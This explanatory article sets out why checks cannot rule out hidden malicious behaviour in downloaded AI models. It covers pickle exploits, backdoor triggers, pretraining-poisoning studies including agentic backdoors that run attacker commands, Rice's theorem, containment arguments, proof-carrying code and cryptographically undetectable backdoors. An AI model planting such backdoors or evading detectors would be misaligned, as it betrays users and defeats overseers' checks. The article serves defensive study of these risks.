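# Running untrusted AI programs: why inspection cannot rule out malicious behaviour

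## What it means to run an AI program you cannot check

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Most current models are neural networks, which use long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a reply or a label. The numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. An engineer can read every weight of the finished model and still be unable to predict from them what the model will do with a given sentence.

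Training a large model is expensive, so most people run one that somebody else trained. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest of the five sharing sites they studied. Some of these repositories belong to well-known companies, but many belong to strangers. Before running a stranger's model, a careful user would like to check that the supplier (whoever made or last altered it) has hidden nothing harmful inside.

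### What arrives in a download

Three parts of a download matter for security: the file that packages the model, the code that loads and runs it, and the weights.

Some model file formats can carry instructions as well as numbers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) divides formats into code-based and data-based ones. The most common code-based format is pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so an attack can succeed before the model processes any input. Data-based formats such as safetensors and GGUF restrict a file to a fixed layout of data, as *DITTO* (2026) explains. Safetensors encodes only the values of the weights, and according to *PickleBall* (2025) it has passed independent security audits.

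A file of bare weights is useless without code that specifies how they fit together. Standard software libraries supply this code for common designs, but a new design often needs its own. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. If the user agrees to trust this code, it runs when the model loads, with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can steal passwords, record keystrokes or give an outsider control of the machine. This is why Digregorio and colleagues write that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem". They also found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in two tools that promised to load complete models safely from data-based files. Each let an attacker run code of their choice.

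Weights cause harm through what the model outputs, rather than by issuing commands to the operating system. The harm occurs when a person or another program acts on that output, such as when a programmer pastes in insecure code or a filter lets through an attack. When the model works as an agent, software turns its outputs directly into commands and other actions, so there may be no person in between to notice.

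Malware scanning covers only the file and the code. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page states that the site scans every file in a repository. Such tools search for known malicious patterns and suspicious instructions, and a harmful act in a file or script has to appear somewhere as an instruction. Hostile weights contain no such instructions. They are a table of numbers with the same size and layout as a harmless model's weights, and the same harmless multiplication routine processes both. Microsoft, which offers a malware scanner for models, treats hidden behaviour in weights as a separate problem that needs separate tools. Scanning can also miss malicious files and code, since Digregorio and colleagues showed that an attacker could distribute exploits for their six vulnerabilities past the scanners on Hugging Face.

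### Backdoors, triggers and access

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only under conditions they know. The input or condition that sets it off is the trigger. In an early academic example, an image classifier read traffic signs correctly, except that it reported a different sign when a stop sign had a small visual mark on it. Such a model passes ordinary accuracy tests because the test images do not contain the mark.

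The definition depends on intent, which cannot be read from the weights. A network that consistently mislabels one category may have a backdoor or may just have been poorly trained, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. Networks also learn false shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The programme's detectors raised many false alarms over ordinary errors of this sort.

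How much an examiner can do also depends on access. An examiner with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access has the complete description of the model, including its weights. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model technically has white-box access. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) nevertheless assumes a downloader who can only query the model, on the grounds that such people typically cannot see the training data or compare the weights with an untampered original. That assumption is probably right for a hobbyist. A company or a government laboratory can do much more with the weights, though it too will usually lack the training data.

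### The supplier moves first

A threat model is a description of what the attacker and the defender each know and can do. Here the attacker is the supplier, who has full control of the weights. The supplier also knows which checks exist, because researchers publish their detectors, and can choose the model with those checks in mind. The defender is the user, who receives the finished model with no reliable account of how it was made.

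*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the contest between attacker and examiner as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to give the examiner an honestly trained model or one that the attacker has altered. The examiner has full white-box access and knows the general method of attack, but not the trigger, the target behaviour or the random choices made during the attack. The examiner must then say whether the model was altered. Guessing succeeds half the time, so a check is useful only to the extent that it does better than that. These rules are generous to the examiner, who in practice may not know the method of attack at all.

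The user also needs assurance about every possible input, because the supplier needs only one that triggers malicious behaviour. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 10<sup>30</sup> years, and current models accept inputs thousands of times longer.

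Engineers often accept incomplete testing, and for accidental faults this is reasonable. If a model shows no failures on *n* inputs drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, a standard statistical result gives 95% confidence that its failure rate in use is below about 3/*n*, or roughly three in a million after a million clean tests. This result holds only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. An attacker who knows which input triggers malicious behaviour can send it on the first attempt, even though it may turn up by chance only once in 10<sup>40</sup> inputs. Accidental faults are also easier to test for because they do not change in response to the tests, and an honest maker will help to look for them.

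### How a model becomes hostile

In the simplest case, whoever trained the model is malicious. This may be the original maker, or someone who fine-tunes a respected model (continues its training on a small set of new examples) and uploads the result as an improved version.

An insider can do the same inside an honest organisation, because employees already have legitimate access to data, code and weights. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code, although few details are public. Compromised tools would work as well as a compromised employee. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that planted a backdoor in programs whose source code was clean.

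Attackers can also tamper with a model after its release. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker can copy a harmless model and publish an altered version, hijack a trusted maintainer's account, or change the files on their way to the user. They are discussing the code that accompanies a model, but an attacker can also deliver altered weights in all three ways.

The remaining way to attack a model is to poison its training data, which requires no access to the developer. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would have made large models hard to poison. If the share were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million tokens to poison a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens.

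*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights (also called parameters), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The deliberately mild backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's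 training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged output, and in the models where the backdoor worked, perplexity rose by more than 200.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant it.

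Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the further training developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent before release. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic says in its own account of the work that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

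Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, kept the post-training clean, and tested whether the finished agent would run an attacker's command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other kind, the largest model reached only 10.5%. On standard tests after pretraining, poisoned and clean models of the largest size scored 58.5% and 58.3%, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning. The main runs used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 250 documents in the 2025 study. Some effect remained in the largest model when the poisoning rate was two hundred times lower, close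 to the quantity in that study.

Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend from these figures for poison that used planted public comments, with no trigger, to bias a model's preferences. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Behaviour tied to a rare trigger may survive later training better than a general bias because clean examples seldom contain the trigger, but neither study tests this explanation.

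Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the poisoner must commit to the documents before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model. Getting documents into a particular dataset may also be harder than writing them. Both points help the developer, who holds the data and can search it, but they help the downloader only if the developer searched well. An honest developer can therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it, so trusting the developer's intentions is not enough reason to trust the weights.

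### "We found nothing" and "there is nothing"

An AI program contains nothing malicious if its output is free of hidden harm for every input it accepts. Inspectors who report that they found nothing have shown only that a particular set of checks, on particular inputs, raised no alarm. A harmless program would pass those checks, but passing them does not prove that a program is harmless. By Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no general procedure can decide this for every program.

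A clean result can still be evidence that a model is safe. Let *d* be the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and *f* the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. When a model passes, the odds that it has a backdoor are multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). If *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this factor is about 0.105, and a suspicion of one in 100 falls to about one in 940. This reduction is useful, but it depends on *d* being 0.9 for the models this supplier would release. If the supplier runs the same detector first and releases a backdoored model only if it passes, *d* is zero. The factor is then slightly above one, so a pass does not lower the suspicion. Detection rates measured on backdoors built without regard to the detector do not carry over to a supplier who has studied it.

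Most models on a public site are presumably what their makers describe, so one can fairly object that treating every unverified model as hostile makes a rare danger the normal case. Researchers have found ordinary malware in model repositories, but Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". However, this lack of sightings has the same weakness as a clean scan, because it relies on detectors that a capable supplier would have tried to pass. Reese and colleagues do not take it as a guarantee of safety either. Users can treat an unverified model as hostile without accusing its maker, because the decision depends on how much damage the model could do if the checks were wrong.

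Several widely used programs already apply that rule. The security policy of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, warns that using an untrusted model "is equivalent to running untrusted code". The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, counts a model as untrusted if its developer is unknown or its data came from unknown sources, and tells users to always run such models in an isolated environment. Isolation protects the machine from malicious code but does not make the model's answers safe to act on. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* let developers assume that a model is as safe as the browser's other code if they can verify where it came from and how it reached them.

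## Computability theory: no general test for malicious programs

Rice's theorem belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer with no limit on time or memory. The theorem rests on an older result about determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever finish.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. Determining this is called the halting problem.

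Suppose a perfect halting test, D, exists. Given the text of any program and any input, D always finishes and correctly reports whether the program halts or runs forever on that input. A programmer could then write another program, G, which takes the text of a program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If D reports that it halts, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D reports about it. D is wrong in either case, so no perfect halting test exists.

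An observer who runs a program will eventually see it halt if it ever does, but a program that is still running tells the observer little, because even tiny programs can run for an extremely long time before halting. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. One machine with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and another with six states runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

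### From halting to malice

A perfect malice test, M, would read any program, always finish, and correctly report whether that program ever does harm. Assume for now that everyone agrees on what counts as harm, such as deleting the user's files. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program W that does two things in order:

1. W runs T on I inside a sealed simulation, so that nothing T does can affect the outside world.
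2. If the simulation finishes, W deletes the user's files.

W does harm exactly when T halts on I. Anyone could therefore test whether T halts on I by writing W, which takes a few lines, and running M on it. M would answer "malicious" if T halts and "harmless" if it never does, which would make M a perfect halting test. M cannot exist because no such test exists. This holds even if M can read all of W's code and run for any length of time, so neither white-box access nor more computing power would make M possible.

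Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which the simulated computation searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The program checks these even numbers in turn and opens a safe if it finds an exception. It is harmless only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture.

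Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1951. His theorem states that any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof extends the one for W. Suppose that a program that loops forever and does nothing lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since a test for one is also a test for the other.) Let Q be any program that has the property. For any T and I, write a program that first simulates T on I and then behaves like Q. If T halts on I, the new program behaves like Q and so has the property. If T never halts, the new program does nothing and so lacks it. A test for the property would again decide whether T halts on I.

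Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to their text, so a malware scanner can always decide whether a file contains a particular string. Even for behaviour, the theorem rules out only a tool that always finishes, catches every malicious program and never flags a harmless one. Engineers can build a useful tool by giving up one of these guarantees, for example by accepting that it will reject some harmless programs.

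Pérez-Acle shows that the difficulty of checking a program depends on the requirement. If the program must never perform a forbidden act, a gatekeeper who runs it for long enough will catch any violation, but no set of mechanically checkable rules can clear every program that complies. Confidentiality is harder to check because some leaks cannot be confirmed either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one report stops short, the gatekeeper cannot tell whether the program has finished or is merely slow. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some built to contradict their examiner, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs seldom cause the problem, but a hostile supplier can build programs that do.

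### Cohen's virus argument

Fred Cohen applied this reasoning to security in the 1980s. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other software by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes an altered one. He wrote his first virus in eight hours for a shared Unix machine, and in each of five trials it gave him full control of the system in under an hour.

To show that no program can recognise every virus, Cohen assumed that a perfect detector existed and imagined a program that runs this detector on its own code. If the detector reports a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector reports that the program is clean, the program infects other programs. The detector is wrong either way, just as D was wrong about G.

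Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour does not solve the problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only on certain inputs, so an observer would have to recognise those inputs in advance, which is the original problem again. A backdoor is a trigger-based behaviour, and Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting such behaviour among the undecidable problems of malware analysis.

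Cohen also pointed out that a detector can be written for any particular virus, although every detector can be evaded by some virus. Antivirus software can therefore be useful even though perfect detection is impossible. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and recommends methods that work well in practice. That advice suits a defender who faces mostly old or careless attacks, but it is less reassuring against a supplier who tests a model on the published detectors before releasing it, because this supplier does by hand what Cohen's imaginary program does automatically. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, although he thought it unacceptable for people who wanted to benefit from one another's work.

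### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) applied the same argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more capable than the best human minds. They divide containment into two tasks. The first is to decide whether a program will harm humans when it receives a particular input, and the second is to let it run only if it will not. To prove that the first task is undecidable, they use the construction of W but replace the file deletion with an explicit harmful operation. They then assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program. From this they conclude that containment is incomputable.

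The paper's definition of containment requires the controller to block every harmful run and permit every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything would prevent all harm but fail this definition, as would one that permits only the runs it can prove harmless. The theorem shows that no controller can sort every run correctly, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Pérez-Acle makes the distinction explicit by separating the programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those that it may admit. The gatekeeper then needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones.

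### The finite-machine objection

The halting proof assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. This objection is even stronger for neural networks, as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and then stops, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and a checker could run the network on each one and examine the output. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) similarly notes that a deterministic language model with bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

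Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding whether a fixed network with bounded input can produce a harmful output, provided that somebody can recognise harm in an output. But there are too many possible inputs to check, even for prompts of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of one sentence.

Time limits have a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that any rule becomes decidable if it covers only a program's first *T* steps. However, a checker that is always right must take about *T* steps on some programs, so checking them takes about as long as running them for the whole period.

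A checker could avoid trying every input by analysing the network's arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied this approach in *Reluplex* for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any given combination of units that pass their input through and units that output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But a network with *n* units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> such combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units.

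Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, in which the task is to determine whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition on a list. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a small ReLU network whose output counts the satisfied conditions. Determining whether any input makes the output equal the total number of conditions then solves the puzzle. Searching for a trigger has the same form, because it means determining whether any input makes the network produce a certain output.

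NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, could ignore many units during its search. It proved several properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for avoiding aircraft collisions. One property was that a network would always report no conflict when the other aircraft was far enough away.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. The largest network in the 2026 edition of an annual competition for these tools had 138 million parameters. The runner-up's makers built their tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. Still, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". Transformers, the design behind most language models, are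 especially difficult. The competition included two transformer image classifiers, which their designers had deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The tools had to prove that a classifier's answer would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of its range. This is a much smaller question than whether a model with billions of parameters hides something harmful.

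Theoretical work on transformers gives little reason to expect a general shortcut. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for an idealised class of transformers with no limit on input length, no algorithm can decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. Limiting the length makes the question decidable for that class, but it is still NP-hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with fixed-precision arithmetic, which is closer to how real hardware calculates, and again allows inputs of any length. A small transformer of this kind can count to such large numbers that the shortest input it accepts may be doubly exponential in length, far too long to write down. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for deciding whether such an input exists takes doubly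 exponential time in the worst case.

None of these results proves that a supplier can produce a hard case on demand, because a problem can be hard in the worst case while the examples people know how to construct are easy. Proving that an attacker can reliably plant something examiners cannot find requires cryptographic assumptions, and undetectable backdoors rely on these assumptions.

### When agents make the problem unbounded again

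A language model that gives one reply of limited length is a finite machine. An agent can do more because its software calls the model repeatedly, saves results and feeds them into later calls. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory that it could read and write. Without changing any weights, he designed prompts that made the system simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. With unlimited memory, such a system can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to it.

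*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later proved that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine with no separate memory if it can keep extending its output indefinitely. The proof uses 2,027 rules, and a single system prompt made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every one correctly.

The unbounded case therefore applies again when an agent has no fixed limit on its steps or storage. An agent that can download and run software may also end up doing anything that the software does. Actual disks are finite, so one could still call the whole system a finite machine, but a single megabit of storage already has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, too many to check one by one. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This makes its behaviour decidable again, though deciding it may still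 take more computation than is practical.

### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

The most important reply to the impossibility theorems is that they concern arbitrary programs, whereas a user can refuse any program that does not come with a proof of safety. The supplier then has to find the proof, and the user only has to check it, which is usually far easier.

George Necula and Peter Lee turned this idea into a working method in the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, addressed the case of an operating system that has to run a stranger's code in its most sensitive part, the kernel. The method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

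1. The user publishes a safety policy, which states exactly what outside code may do, such as which parts of memory it may read.
2. The supplier writes the program and constructs a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer derives from the program a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small, simple program checks that the supplier's proof really does prove this statement. If it does, the user runs the code.

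The user does not need to know or trust the supplier. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that if an attacker alters the program or the proof, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee used the method for packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Their filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that checked each memory access as the program ran.

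Proof-carrying code is consistent with Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to classify every program. Users reject harmless programs whose suppliers cannot find a proof, along with the dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle proves that some loss of safe programs is unavoidable, since any reliable set of checkable rules that takes *n* bits to write down fails to admit some safe program of about *n* bits. This loss matters little to most users. The practical difficulty is producing the proofs. Necula doubted that the method would scale to realistic programs if suppliers had to verify finished code, and preferred compilers that generate the proof while they translate the program.

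Alfonseca and colleagues rejected formal verification for superintelligence. They argued that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. Melo and colleagues are more optimistic and propose starting with a small set of components that provably halt and have the desired property, then combining them only in ways that preserve both. Developers could build an unlimited number of AI systems this way, each guaranteed by its construction to halt and have the property.

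Halting is the easier of the two guarantees. The layers of a neural network already halt, and a limit on output length makes a language model halt too, but its maker may still have planted a backdoor. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, and that checking for alignment may still be impractical. They suggest that a feasible check should involve something like 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities, but there are about 2<sup>312</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens alone.

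To enforce the desired property itself, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. A judge, which is a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false, checks each answer before release. If the judge rejects the answer, the system instead returns a fixed response that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the weights contain, so checking each output replaces checking the model. The guarantee depends on how the judge is defined, and they identify defining it as the main practical difficulty.

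### Why nobody can write the specification

A proof needs an exact statement. Necula's policies refer to memory addresses and types of data, and the specifications in the verification competition refer to ranges of numbers. The impossibility theorems define harm even more simply, by including a harmful operation in the programming language. A language model produces text and has no such operation. Whether the text does harm depends on what it means, who acts on it and in what circumstances.

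The same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Instructions for disabling a burglar alarm are useful to both electricians and burglars, code that skips a password check may be fine in a test but disastrous on a live website, and a drug dose may be right for one patient but dangerous for another. A specification based only on the text could not distinguish the harmless cases from the harmful ones. One that took account of the circumstances would need a formal description of medicine, computer security and everything else that users ask about. Some harm is also spread across many answers, as when a model slightly favours one company's products but never gives a single answer that a judge could reject.

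Developers could train a second model to judge the first model's outputs and use its verdicts as the specification. A proof would then show only that the first model never produces an output that the second model rejects. The second model would make mistakes, and a supplier with a copy of it could search for harmful outputs that it accepts.

A developer can prove narrower specifications, such as that a program never opens a network connection or that a model's output is always a number between 0 and 1. Proof-carrying code could also guarantee that the software running a model stays within its own memory. That guarantee would hold for both harmless and hostile weights, because the same software runs both.

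## Cryptography: backdoors that provably escape detection

Computability theory shows that every general-purpose checker fails on some program, but not that a hostile supplier can hide a backdoor in a neural network from every feasible test. Since 2022, several groups have used cryptography to prove that this is possible, although each proof covers only certain kinds of model or examiner. The supplier protects the backdoor with a problem that is easy to solve with a secret key and infeasible to solve without it.

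*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the firm may have hidden a mechanism that turns any refusal into an approval when the applicant changes a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. The bank would like a test that exposes any such mechanism.

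### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first replaces honest training and produces a model and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models made this way from honestly trained ones.

Training involves random choices, so each method can produce many models. A test's advantage is the probability that it flags an altered model minus the probability that it flags an honest one. In the coin-toss game described earlier, a test with advantage *a* is right with probability (1 + *a*)/2.

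Honest and altered models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, which the supplier can raise to make detection harder. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*<sup>*c*</sup> for every fixed *c*. For example, 2<sup>−*n*</sup> is negligible, and at *n* = 128 it is about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. An examiner could not make up for such a small advantage by running more tests.

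This definition covers every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably change a model's accuracy. Earlier researchers often called a backdoor undetectable when it only evaded the detectors available at the time. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this leads to "cat-and-mouse games", in which new detectors catch existing backdoors and new backdoors then evade those detectors.

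### Black-box access

The most general theorem applies to examiners who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, a supplier can add a backdoor that these examiners cannot detect to any classifier, however it was trained. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Websites scramble stored passwords with functions believed to be one-way, so that a thief who steals the list cannot simply unscramble it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all modern cryptography depends on them.

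In this theorem, the examiner may choose each query based on earlier answers, and may also query the original model for comparison. Finding a single input on which the two models differ is still infeasible, even if the examiner can read the altered model's complete description, including its weights.

Reading the description might still reveal that something is wrong, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who can see the weights. A downloader might therefore have reason to reject the model without finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The theorem is more discouraging for customers of a hosted service, who never see the weights.

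The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing some triggering inputs does not help anyone make new ones. If the bank caught several manipulated applications, it could confirm that the model had a backdoor, but it could not use them to work out which others would succeed. It would have to withdraw the model or check its decisions in some other way.

### White-box access to small networks

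An examiner with white-box access has much more information, and the theorems cover far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output). Their proofs don't cover large language models, which have dozens of layers.

One kind of backdoor uses random Fourier features, a method that sets the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Cryptographers know of no efficient algorithm that does this for every lattice, even on a quantum computer. Lattice problems therefore became a leading basis for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand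 attacks by quantum computers.

The other kind is a ReLU network whose hidden layer is also random. Here the proof relies on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network of points. Current encryption standards do not depend on this problem, so a fast solution would cause less disruption elsewhere than a fast solution to lattice problems.

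In both cases the examiner can see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The supplier runs the prescribed training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An examiner who repeated the training with those numbers would get the same model and see nothing wrong. Proof that the supplier used the right program and data therefore does not rule out a backdoor unless it also covers where the random numbers came from.

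Unlike the black-box backdoor, these white-box backdoors are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggering input can learn to trigger the backdoor on any other input. A supplier who used one openly would therefore soon lose control of it.

The theorems also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Some training methods aim to produce robust classifiers, which have no adversarial examples. Suppose a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in classifiers made by such a method. Every input to the altered classifier then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can tell this classifier from a robust one. An efficient certifier that approved the robust classifiers and rejected the altered ones would be such a test, so it cannot exist.

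### Larger networks and program obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. With a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs have the same size and their outputs match on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating their black-box backdoor to hide it from examiners who can read the weights, but thought the guarantee was too weak because an examiner could immediately tell an obfuscated model from an ordinary one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that honest suppliers obfuscate their models too, as they might to protect trade secrets or private training data. If one-way functions and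 indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a supplier in this setting can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The result holds for any method of training a neural network, as long as obfuscation is the last step before release.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the approach to language models. Text is harder to handle than images because a word cannot be changed imperceptibly, as the brightness of a pixel can. Their extension therefore assumes access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

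The researchers who devised these constructions call them "purely theoretical", and nobody has obfuscation of this strength that is efficient enough for a large network. Even if it became practical, users could simply refuse obfuscated models while most open-weight models remain unobfuscated. This defence would stop working if obfuscation became normal in the industry, so companies that adopted it to protect their secrets would make backdoors easier to hide.

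### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Under the theorems from 2022 and 2024, an examiner with enough computing power might still detect the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) rules this out for a class of networks with many layers.

Total variation distance measures the difference between honest and altered models. It is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long the test runs. If *p* and *q* are the probability densities of honest and altered models, the distance equals half the integral of |*p* − *q*|. It is 0 if the two kinds of model are equally likely to have any given set of weights, and 1 if a perfect test exists. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the distance between the full descriptions of the models, weights included, approaches zero as the networks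 grow.

Suppose the distance is 0.01 and a model is equally likely to be altered or unaltered. The best possible test of that one model, even with unlimited computing power, is then right with probability (1 + 0.01)/2, or 50.5%. In 1,000 such trials, it would be right about 505 times on average, compared with 500 for a coin toss.

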